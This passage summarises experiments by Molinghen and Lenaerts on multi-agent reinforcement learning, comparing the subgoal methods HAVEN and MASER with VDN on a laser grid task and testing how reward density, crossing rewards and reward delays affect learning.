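Molinghen and Lenaerts trained agents with two methods that choose their own subgoals. HAVEN uses a high-level policy to assign subgoals to the agents. MASER picks states with a high expected return and adds a reward for reaching them. On a task with four agents and three lasers, neither method did better over 16 runs than VDN, a simpler method without subgoals. Earlier work had shown that VDN could not complete this task. Both HAVEN and MASER completed it when Molinghen and Lenaerts removed the zero-incentive dynamics.

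Their explanation is that both methods implicitly need a subgoal to be rewarded before they can find it. A method that ranks states by expected return can't identify the far side of a laser as useful if no agent has ever received a reward for going there. The published comparison measures how often agents reach the exits, so it doesn't show whether HAVEN also set degenerate targets.

Making rewards more frequent doesn't necessarily help an agent reach its goal. In another small grid world, 3 of 101 possible transitions earned reward. Removing up to four unrewarded transitions raised the rewarded share slightly, but agents that moved at random then reached the exit less often, because the removed transitions had made it easier to reach.

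A reward close to the essential step helped. In a version with two lasers, Molinghen and Lenaerts rewarded the team the first time each agent crossed each laser, and used potential-based shaping to keep the best policy unchanged. Over 30 runs, agents learned a good policy much faster with these rewards than without them. Delaying each reward by one to four steps made the results worse, especially at longer delays. In this test the designers already knew which crossings to reward, while HAVEN and MASER had to discover them.
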